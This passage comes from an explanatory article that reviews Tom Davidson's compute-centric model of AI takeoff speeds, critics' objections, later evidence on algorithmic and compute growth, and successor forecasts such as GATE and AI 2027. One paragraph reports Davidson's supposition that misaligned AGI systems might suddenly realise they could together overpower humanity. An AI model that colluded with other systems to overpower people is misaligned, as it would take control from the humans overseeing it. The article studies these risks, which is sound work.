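The model's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors for the same distribution of training requirements. A tenth of the simulations reached full automation before 2030, and a fifth had not reached it by 2070. With the lower training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median was late 2033.

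According to the Open Philanthropy summary, the largest part of the difference from Bio Anchors comes from AI systems short of AGI, which speed up research and increase the money available for chips. In the best-guess scenario, these systems bring AGI forward by about six years. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on training adds about two years, and running a model for longer to make up for a smaller training run adds about five. These add up to more than ten years, but the model also includes some factors that delay AGI.

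### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, unless people deliberately slowed down. By superintelligence he meant AI that far surpasses humans at practically all cognitive tasks. The forecast was a by-product of the framework, which he had designed mainly to study the years before AGI.

Davidson started from the pace of human research, which was doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly every year. He argued that the computers used to train AGI could afterwards run enough copies of it to multiply research labour more than tenfold. The copies wouldn't sleep, might think faster than people and would be superhuman at some tasks. He concluded that the first doubling after AGI would probably take a month or less.

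Davidson also worked through an example with a slower starting point. If 20,000 good researchers double algorithmic efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposed that by the time of AGI the easy discoveries would be gone and a doubling would take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. An AGI trained with 10^32 FLOP could run as about 100 million copies on a tenth of the hardware used to train it. If each copy does a researcher's work, the doubling takes about two weeks, and Davidson allowed a month. The example assumes that 100 million researchers can divide up the work without slowing each other down.

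The pace after the first doubling depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gave a probability of about 65% to a software intelligence explosion, which he calls a "software-only singularity". His median guess was that it would last for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude before slowing. An increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude would be like having every AGI think 300 times as fast. That is a little over eight doublings, which would take less than nine months at a steady rate of one a month. The forecast therefore doesn't require the doublings to get faster, as long as they don't get much slower. It separately assumes that a few hundred times as much useful thinking amounts to superintelligence.

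Davidson listed several reasons superintelligence could take longer to follow AGI. Better algorithms might have become much harder to find by then, or researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments and for training runs that last months. If AGI needed less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there might be too few chips to run many copies of it. He still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI, partly because AI would already have been speeding up the design and manufacture of chips.

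He nonetheless thought that a sudden change of pace was more likely to come from the transition to AGI than from what happened afterwards. If AGIs double their own output in a month, they can then do the same amount of research in half the time, so the next doubling takes half a month if it is no harder than the first, and longer if it is any harder. Each doubling therefore takes more than half as long as the one before, unless some other input, such as chips, is also growing rapidly. But if AI output takes a year to double just before AGI and a week just after it, the pace has jumped 52-fold.

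### Which assumptions matter most?

Davidson and Epoch AI tested how much the forecast depends on each input by moving it from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute needed to train AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. These are also among the least certain inputs, because nobody had trained either of the systems they describe.

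The third is the penalty for many researchers working in parallel, which is λ in the idea production function, and the fourth is the returns to software research, r. The fifth is how much easier it is to automate AI and chip research than other work. The sixth is how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, which the model represents with ρ. The seventh and last is how far a longer running time can make up for a smaller training run.

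Epoch AI called this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. For instance, the severity of the remaining bottleneck may matter far more when AI can automate nearly all research tasks than when it can automate only a few.

### Conclusions that don't depend on the framework

Davidson wrote *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* to explain the conclusions he thought would hold even for readers who rejected the compute-centric approach. These include the links between takeoff speed and the difficulty of developing AGI, and the short time from AGI to superintelligence. But he derived his main probabilities for the length of takeoff by adjusting the model's Monte Carlo results, so readers who reject the model have less reason to accept them.

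Davidson concluded that smooth progress can still be very fast. Leaving aside sudden jumps, he estimated about a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs only about ten times the training compute. He suggested that chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of human tasks, in which case a tenfold increase in training compute might take AI from 20% of those tasks to all of them. He also expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold.

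He also put about 40% on a takeoff of more than five years. One argument for a slow takeoff is that AI could automate the first 20% of today's tasks with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. Machines may have done this with more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture. The Open Philanthropy summary also mentions board games as evidence, since AI took decades to cross the human range in chess, draughts and Go.

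Davidson also raised his probability of AGI by 2060. For AGI not to arrive by then, it would have to be hard to build, and the world would also have to reach about 2040 without any AI useful enough to speed up research and attract the investment that would bring AGI within the following two decades.

His forecasts for the economy depended on whether developers could align AGI, or make it do what they intend. If they could, he expected organisations to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, even though AI might gain the necessary capabilities in only three. Adoption would lag because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. If AGI was misaligned, its impact could arrive very suddenly, when the systems realised that together they could overpower humanity.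 He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI capable of this would exist before AI was adding even $3 trillion a year to the world economy, the equivalent of automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

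## What are the main objections to the framework?

Some critics thought Davidson's framework left out obstacles that would delay AGI by years, while others thought it set the requirements for AGI far too high. The longest case for delay is Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, which he posted on the LessWrong forum with Davidson's encouragement. Kannegieter accepted that investment, automation and research feed one another, but gave five independent reasons why they might do so more slowly than Davidson expected: AI's lack of common sense, worsening data, disappointing economic growth, duplicated research, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. These mostly concern when AGI arrives rather than how long takeoff lasts.

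### Does AGI need new ideas?

Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the assumption also allows the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the extra compute and design the training run. But if no amount would have been enough, the calculation has no compute requirement to start from.

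Kannegieter argued that the models of 2020 would be too unreliable for many jobs, even with infinite compute, because they learn correlations and can't form abstract rules that apply to new situations. He cited a finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. He also cited a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on which the best program in November 2023 scored 31% and people averaged 84%. Until someone solved this problem, he thought, companies would keep people in charge of any work where a single error could be catastrophic.

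The puzzle evidence is out of date because leading models have since passed the human average on the original puzzles. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 87.5% in December 2024. This doesn't show that Davidson's assumption is right, because the newer models are not 2020 algorithms with more compute. They may contain some of the new ideas that Kannegieter said were necessary.

Davidson's framework counts any new idea as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. That works if the idea reduces the compute needed to train AGI, but not if it makes AGI possible for the first time. Bio Anchors allowed for this by letting users assign some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough.

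Kannegieter is right that the forecast depends on an unproven assumption, but that doesn't mean AGI will take longer. A commenter named Nathan agreed with him that bigger language models wouldn't become AGI, but expected them to be good enough to help researchers find a better design. If that design needed much less data and compute, AGI could arrive suddenly.

### Could capability jump?

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long expected a jump of this kind. Their best-known argument is that modest differences between apes' brains had little effect on what they achieved until humans appeared and went to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for engineering, so large gains were available once it began to favour the relevant abilities. He argued that AI developers work on useful abilities directly, so they should make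 such gains gradually.

Davidson constructed a version of the argument that avoids this reply. In it, evolution selects only for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons and then, by accident, humans, who run slowly but build cars and rockets. Speed still jumps, even though evolution was selecting for it all along. Davidson thought such a history would be two or three times as likely if AI capabilities could also jump. But he changed his estimates only slightly, because this is a single imaginary case and evolution differs from AI research in important ways.

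Davidson treated the argument for sudden jumps as evidence that the effective FLOP gap might be extremely small. In his review of the framework, Scott Alexander questioned this because a sufficiently new method might work at any level of compute, including the level developers already had, and no gap size can describe that possibility. Davidson's published probabilities partly account for it, since he raised the chance of a very short takeoff by hand to cover such jumps.

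The critics are therefore right about the model, but they haven't shown that a jump is likely. Davidson's estimate of about a 6% chance is a rough guess, and someone who thinks 50% is more reasonable has little reason to rely on his simulations. Alexander concluded that the model describes how the current approach to AI will proceed, and that readers can decide whether to accept it.

### Is the evidence for the gap good enough?

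Even without a jump, the forecast needs an estimate of the gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert who reviewed a draft thought that some of Davidson's evidence measured the wrong thing. The gap depends on how much harder some paid tasks are for AI than others, but the compute needed to take AI from amateur to champion at Go measures the range of human skill at one task. As an estimate of the gap, that amount may be too large, because only the best players can earn a living from Go, or too small, because other work may be far harder for AI than Go is.

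The reviewer objected to the way Davidson averaged low estimates of the gap, based on brains, with higher ones based on language tests. In an image the reviewer borrowed from Moravec, human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. The gap is the difference in height between the lowest ground and the highest peak, so evidence from one part of the landscape gives only a minimum. The reviewer argued that when every estimate is a minimum, the largest is the one to use. The language tests alone suggested a gap of at least 4 orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error might add another 4, for a total of more than 8.

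Davidson had already acknowledged much of this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, noting that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale and ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. The reviewer's argument is still stronger. If 4 is closer to a minimum than to a middle estimate, takeoff is probably slower than Davidson's median. The effect is smaller if AI research is among the tasks automated early, which the reviewer thought possible because programs can often check code automatically and the work needs few robots.

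A related problem is that the Full Takeoff Model calculates the compute requirements for the easiest 20% of tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% and for all tasks. By Davidson's best guesses, AI needs about 10^30.6 FLOP to do 5% of tasks, 10^32 to do 20%, and 10^36 to do all of them. If the last tasks turn out to be a thousand times harder, so that AGI needs 10^39 FLOP while 20% still needs 10^32, the model lowers the requirement for 5% to 10^29.5, even though the easy tasks haven't changed. As a result, investors in the model recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

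Davidson's defence is that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable guess under uncertainty, but it poorly represents the beliefs of someone who has learned something new about only the hardest tasks.

### Can anyone measure the share of tasks?

Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, such as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This would be easy to check, but AI might become extremely capable while bottlenecks kept growth low. Measuring the share of tasks AI could automate avoids that problem and fits economic models of automation.

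The framework also assumes a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks in any economy change. AI will create new tasks for people, and it may do kinds of thinking that people never could. Weighting tasks by their share of total pay is also a problem, because a task's share falls as machines make it cheaper. For example, the reviewer noted that translation would count for less in 2020 than it did before good translation software. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the forecast changed.

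Davidson suggested accounting for new tasks by raising the training requirement for AGI to include them and making the remaining bottlenecks more severe. But the tasks people will be doing when AGI arrives depend on how long takeoff lasts, so users would have to guess the length of takeoff, which the model is meant to estimate, before they could enter the inputs.

Even in 2023, people disagreed about how much work AI could already automate. Davidson inferred from the small size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks. Alexander replied that AI companies capture only part of the value they create, especially when they give their products away. He wrote that a three-year takeoff would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs.

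The critics are right here, and Davidson had already conceded that the percentages are hard to measure. The metric also misses some of the milestones that matter most for safety. For example, Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary that the framework can't forecast when AI will become superhuman at deception.

### What if good data runs out?

The model treats algorithms and compute as the inputs to AI and leaves out data and training environments. Kannegieter thought that data might run short (later estimates of the limits differ widely) and also get worse. AI-generated text is spreading across the web, and models trained on it may gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing. Hiring people to write new data might not help, because one study found that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had used language models to do the work.

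Some of the threats he listed are legal and political. Courts might ban models trained on copyrighted books or pictures, and publishers such as the *New York Times* were already withdrawing their material. Unions and professional bodies might refuse to let AI learn from their members' work. He thought most of these efforts would fail, but American doctors are well organised, and healthcare makes up 18% of the US economy.

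The obvious remedy for a data shortage is for AI to generate training data deliberately. Kannegieter told Davidson that breakthroughs in this would certainly help, provided the individual examples and their overall mix reflected the world accurately. Nathan doubted that there was a shortage and thought that AI needed better algorithms instead. Kannegieter replied that good data was clearly lacking in robotics and specialised knowledge.

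The photograph comparison is too pessimistic, because developers can keep earlier human writing when they add new text. His point about specialised knowledge is stronger, since much expertise was never written down. With a shortage like that, AI would automate well-documented work early and other jobs much later, so the takeoff would be longer, not just later. Davidson's model has no direct way to represent such a shortage.

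### Growth, researchers and Taiwan

Kannegieter argues that automation may raise economic output less than Davidson expected. A firm can profit from replacing a worker with AI that is merely good enough, without producing much more than before. If automation multiplies output by 1.5, rather than by 2 as in the model, there is less money for chips and research. But as Kannegieter conceded in his exchange with Davidson, investors can put a larger share of output into AI even if output doesn't grow. In Davidson's calculation, economic growth adds only a few percentage points a year to spending on training, so this objection has a modest effect.

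Kannegieter also argued that adding researchers helps less than Davidson assumed. The model's default for λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work, is 0.7. At that value, ten times as many researchers make progress five times as fast. At 0.1, progress is only 1.26 times as fast. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario. Kannegieter thought AI research would be unusually wasteful because rival companies and countries would chase the same discoveries in secret, and because a boom would attract investors who didn't understand the technology.

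A commenter named Daniel replied that secrecy, competition and ignorant investors are normal in many fields. He granted that the hype around AI might be exceptional, but didn't expect this to change the result much. It is also unclear what λ should apply to. If AI writes code so well that every researcher works twice as fast, no extra people are there to duplicate one another's work. Nathan added that copies of an AI can share what they learn almost instantly, so they may resemble one enormous researcher more than a crowd.

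These replies are good reasons not to use a λ of 0.1 for AI labour, and Kannegieter's case for such an extreme value is weak. But λ still matters a great deal. When Alexander set it close to zero, the explosion disappeared from the simulation, because a hundred million AI researchers then achieve little more than a small team.

Kannegieter's remaining argument is that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would disrupt TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI. He estimated that this would set progress back by 20 months, until another manufacturer caught up. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale invasion at 40% by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an expected delay of eight months, which is small beside the other uncertainties in the model. Nathan thought that new American factories would make the risk less important after about five years. The risk is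 a good reason to widen the range of possible dates, but not to move the middle of the range very far.

### Do delays break the feedback loop?

In the simulation, companies start using AI as soon as it is capable enough. Nathan expected real companies to be much slower. New kinds of robots would create shortages of parts that had never been scarce, and owners of existing factories might join displaced workers in lobbying against automation.

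Davidson answers that he was forecasting what AI could do, and that adoption would lag behind. He expected much shorter delays inside AI companies, which face less regulation and have a strong incentive to use their own systems for research. This is a good answer for the economy at large, because other companies can be slow to adopt AI without slowing AI research.

It is less convincing for the research itself. Davidson had partly represented the difficulty of reorganising work by making the gap smaller. The reviewer accepted that this shortens the measured takeoff, but pointed out that a delay affects the path of progress differently from a small gap. Growth can't keep accelerating towards infinity if every improvement takes some minimum time to come into use.

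Training is one such delay. In the last year before full automation, algorithmic efficiency in Davidson's model doubles every two or three months. A large training run might take four months, so efficiency could double before the run finished, without any contribution from the AI being trained. Davidson's uniform 30% allowance for delays can't fix this, because delays matter most at the end, when the modeled progress is fastest. The reviewer's objection is therefore strong against the final burst of progress but much weaker against the years before it.

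### Is the framework too slow?

Several readers thought that Davidson had been far too cautious. One reviewer distrusted the comparisons with the human brain behind his median requirement of 10^36 FLOP, because artificial networks have less noise than brains and do each step faster. The reviewer wouldn't have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections. A network that size would be within a factor of ten of the models that already existed. The reviewer also didn't rule out that a new trick for getting models to reason step by step would be enough to reach AGI within a few years.

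The reviewer also thought that the formula for effective compute undervalued better algorithms, because it assumes that they help small and large training runs equally. A comparison of two designs for language models suggested otherwise. The transformer, which modern language models use, improved faster with extra compute than an older design called the LSTM:

C_LSTM/C₀ = (C_transformer/C₀)^1.18

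C₀ is the amount of compute at which a transformer and an LSTM perform equally well. A transformer with a thousand times C₀ matches an LSTM with about 3,500 times C₀, a 3.5-fold advantage. At a million times C₀, the advantage is 12-fold. If compute rose from about 10^24 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of the time, to Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP for AGI, the advantage would grow about 150-fold. The combined advantage from three such inventions would be several million times larger than the simple formula predicts.

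This estimate extrapolates from one comparison across 12 orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. The direction is more credible because it matches what Gundlach and colleagues later found about large training runs. If the pattern continues, a forecast based on past efficiency gains will give too late a date for AGI.

Davidson could partly answer these critics, because users can lower the training requirement, as he did in the simulations in which AGI arrives around 2033. He also adopted one of the reviewer's suggestions by switching on the trade-off between running time and training compute, which the draft had switched off.

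Alexander objected to Davidson's assumption about investment. Davidson had guessed that the world would recognize AI's importance around 2034. Within months of the report, Alexander thought this was much too late and that the moment might already have passed. Spending in the following years supports his view, and earlier investment brings AGI forward whatever the training requirement is.

AGI could arrive earlier without takeoff being faster. The reviewer thought there was a good chance that new methods would make takeoff much sooner and much faster than Davidson predicted. But if progress followed something like Davidson's model, the reviewer expected takeoff to be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap was probably larger than 4 orders of magnitude.

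### Can anyone test the model?

Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the answer matches prevailing opinion. Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, which leaves plenty of room for this. Its date of 2043 for AGI was close to what many people already believed. Cotra had revised the Bio Anchors date to 2040, earlier than before, partly because Davidson's work had persuaded her. Davidson's model was supposed to give an earlier date than hers because it added the effect of AI on research, but it now gave a later one. Alexander trusted the estimate of takeoff speed more, since there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

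A reader who reviewed Davidson's post on LessWrong nevertheless called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". This view is compatible with most of the objections, because the critics had mainly proposed changes to the model rather than a complete alternative.

The expert reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer valued it as a baseline but expected reality to differ from it substantially, and wanted Davidson to test it. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 and comparing its next ten years with what happened. A match would prove little, however, because Davidson had probably chosen some of the inputs to fit those years. The reviewer also proposed looking for surprising predictions that could be checked by about 2027.

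## How has the framework fared since 2023, and what did later models change?

By late 2026, researchers had measured several of Davidson's inputs, and almost all of them were growing faster than he assumed. The table shows his figures converted to growth per year, alongside later estimates from the survey of evidence by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Input | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Later estimates |
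|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times a year (doubling every 2.5 years) | 3, 3.5 or 10 times a year |
| Compute in the largest training run | 3 to 5 times a year after wake-up, slowing to about 1.6 | 4 to 5 times a year |
| World spending on AI chips | 1.26 times a year after wake-up | No direct figure, but total chip capacity grows 3.3 times a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.26 times a year at first, then faster | No settled rate since 2023 |
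| AI revenue | Under 1% of world output | Still under 1%, but laboratories' revenue roughly triples each year |

### Faster algorithms

The framework was furthest off on algorithmic efficiency, although the later estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. At that rate, developers need a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 3.5 a year for the whole process of making a model, including the training after pretraining, and Ho (2026) estimated 10. These two estimates are hard to reconcile because there are few reliable figures for how much compute developers have used since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for pretraining, which vary with the size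 of the training run, are lower, at 1.5 to 2.5 a year, but still above the framework's 1.3.

None of these studies measures quite what Davidson was trying to estimate. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he knew that algorithms in most fields were doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he expected slower progress towards AGI. Progress towards AGI may still be slower, but his allowance for this now looks too large. Davidson estimated that assuming faster algorithmic progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

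Research effort has also grown much faster, so faster progress doesn't mean that research has become more fruitful. In Davidson's model, spending on software research grew by 20–25% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold each year between 2023 and 2025. In their rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so the returns to research, r, are about 1, a little below Davidson's 1.25. Changing only this value in his model would make takeoff slightly slower.

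A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would have over 700,000 after six years, so hiring has to slow down. Progress in algorithms will then slow down too, unless AI does enough of the research to make up for it.

### More chips, but little revenue

The largest training runs have already been growing about as fast as Davidson expected them to grow after wake-up, 3 to 5 times a year, but he didn't expect wake-up until around 2034.

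Davidson's forecast for spending on chips is further off. If FLOP per dollar has risen at his rate of 1.26 times a year, a 3.3-fold increase in chip capacity each year requires spending to grow 2.6-fold a year. Davidson based his much lower figure on how quickly manufacturers can build new factories. But AI used only a small part of the semiconductor industry's capacity in 2022, so its suppliers could also take over capacity that had been making other things. They can do this only until AI uses most of the industry's capacity.

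These rates would halve the time in Davidson's toy calculation. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the largest training run grows no faster than total chip capacity, effective compute grows tenfold a year. Crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude then takes 4 years without any automation, compared with the 8 years he calculated. But early growth can also lengthen takeoff. If developers already use a large share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, AGI arrives earlier, but they have less room to speed up while crossing the gap.

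AI's effect on the economy gives more reason to expect delay. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in 2026, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years. The survey is evidence for a slow takeoff of impact rather than of capabilities. However, revenue at the leading laboratories has grown about threefold a year, faster than Davidson's estimate that the value of AI was doubling every two years. Revenue also understates AI's value, as Alexander argued in 2023. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots, and concluded that users benefited by much more than the companies earned.

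### What nobody can score yet

Nobody can check Davidson's two most influential inputs, the compute needed to train AGI and the effective FLOP gap, until someone trains AGI.

The disagreement about algorithms makes it hard to say where the world now stands on Davidson's scale, and so hard to test his framework. If the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year from PaLM's 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, it would use about 10^27 FLOP by 2026. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, that run is equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which by Davidson's best guesses isn't enough for AI to do even 5% of cognitive tasks. If efficiency has grown tenfold every year, the run is equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP, and by the same guesses AI can do about 40% of tasks and takeoff has already begun. Both calculations extend trends beyond the years that researchers have measured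 well.

### GATE

Epoch AI, which had coded the Full Takeoff Model for Davidson, published its own model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in March 2025. It connects three modules. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training and inference compute together determine how many tasks AI can do and how much work it does on each. The third turns automation into economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

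GATE differs from Davidson's model mainly in how it sets investment. Davidson chose growth rates for spending and had them rise at wake-up. In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, AI research and other capital. The planner maximises the total value of present and future consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

GATE calculates the growth of AI spending, which Davidson had to guess. If the planner in the model knows that ten times as much compute would automate a large share of jobs in five years, it starts investing before AI has earned much. Building the chips means consuming less now, but the later gain may be far greater. The model makes very rapid expansion expensive, which encourages the planner to spread the construction out.

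More capable AI raises output, which both pays for more AI and makes it more valuable, and this feedback can make economic growth accelerate. How much growth accelerates depends on the user's inputs, including limits on energy and on resources in fixed supply, such as land. Users also choose whether people who lose their tasks to AI all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force permanently. *GATE* lets users compare such scenarios and doesn't give a single estimate of how long takeoff would last.

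GATE's main weakness is its planner, which has perfect foresight in the basic version. Real investors don't know how much compute it takes to automate a job. They also compete with one another, and a company that discovers a better algorithm can't collect all the benefits from others who use it. The basic model is therefore better at showing how much investment would be worthwhile than how much companies will invest. To address this, Epoch AI added one optional setting that makes the planner uncertain about what compute will achieve and another that makes it undervalue research. Both should reduce investment, but users have to choose how strong each effect is.

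Other limitations carry over from Davidson's model. GATE leaves out data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single number and uses a fixed list of tasks. It also omits productivity growth from anything other than AI. Because its feedback runs through the whole economy, it is less useful for studying a laboratory where AI does the research.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, focused on the laboratory and left out the wider economy. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, along with a takeoff forecast. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

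The takeoff forecast divides this period into milestones. AI first becomes a superhuman coder, then surpasses the best human researchers at AI research as a whole, and eventually becomes superintelligent. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI's help and divided that by how much AI would speed them up. They put the speed-up at about 5 times for the superhuman coder and 25 times for the superhuman researcher. A step that would take people four years would take less than ten months at the lower speed-up and about two months at the higher one.

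The AI 2027 forecast is much simpler than the Full Takeoff Model. It uses expert judgement in place of Davidson's equations for research, and chips and world output hardly matter because the process is over so soon. Its takeoff also looks faster than Davidson's, which has a median of three years, but it starts when AI has fully automated coding, and much of Davidson's takeoff may be over by then.

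The weakness is that the answer depends almost entirely on two sets of guesses. Nobody knows from experience how long people would take to build a superhuman researcher unaided, or what research would be like at 25 times the normal speed. Even the forecasters didn't all expect events to move as fast as they do in the scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, later recalled that their timelines model had the superhuman coder arriving in December 2028, while his own median was 2030.

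AI 2027 does have the advantage of making many checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting AI's own contribution to progress, they expected it to take longer, because growth in training compute and staff would slow. By July, new data had raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

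In August the AI Futures Project put the range at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the mid-2026 section, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, had not. Public concern about AI had also risen less than predicted, at least in the survey the forecasters had chosen.

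AI's speed-up of software research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was much further behind than the other measures, which is not visible in the average. It was behind partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began. A scenario can predict benchmark scores and revenue accurately while misjudging how much AI helps to build better AI. Grades given in 2026 also could not test the takeoff itself, which the scenario places in 2027.

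### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its milestone guesses with a full simulation, the AI Futures Model. It keeps the basic feedback loop of Davidson's model but separates research into writing code and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, AI automates coding first and then gets better at taste. In Lifland's version, the best human researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a typical researcher.

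This separation allows AI to take over coding while people still decide what to try. Davidson's model has only one scale of research tasks. The newer model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacture, so it may make long takeoffs look too likely. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, another of its authors, adjust for this by hand.

Its first major milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version set the effective compute needed for this by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete half the time. This ties the model to measurements that didn't exist in 2023, but someone still has to decide which time horizon amounts to an automated coder. The authors now doubt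 that any finite time horizon would be enough.

The date also depends on how the trend continues. Suppose the time horizon needs ten more doublings, and the first takes six months. If every doubling takes six months, all ten take five years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, all ten take a little over three years, and the time horizon becomes infinite after five. The two curves are hard to tell apart at the beginning because successive doublings differ by only a few weeks.

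METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the AI Futures Model's parameter for this effect could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has 8. METR acknowledged that a complex model can be more accurate, but warned that it can also be easier to overfit to past data and more sensitive to its assumptions. The 21-year shift illustrates that sensitivity, and it is longer than most of the disagreements the model is supposed to settle.

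### Coding uplift and revenue

The first revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, to try to reduce the model's dependence on time horizons.

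The forecasters gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

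The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. If these answers are taken literally, uplift minus 1 was doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. With a doubling time of two months instead of five, the automated coder would arrive more than a year earlier.

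The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extrapolated this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company with an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. The AI Futures Project therefore assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

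All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift parameters. Alexander had the same worry about Davidson's model.

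The authors' overall forecasts in August, after they had adjusted the model's results by hand, were much further apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland allowed more time than the model did, to account for possible errors in it and for shortages of data, which the model treats as growing in step with algorithms. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's results and noted that AI 2027's scenario, slowed to 75% of its original pace, also led to an automated coder in 2027. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

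The same update corrected a problem a reviewer had pointed out in Davidson's model. Earlier versions assumed that new algorithms improve AI immediately. The new version simulates the training run of the leading AI system, so a better algorithm helps only once someone has trained a system with it. This change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The November revision

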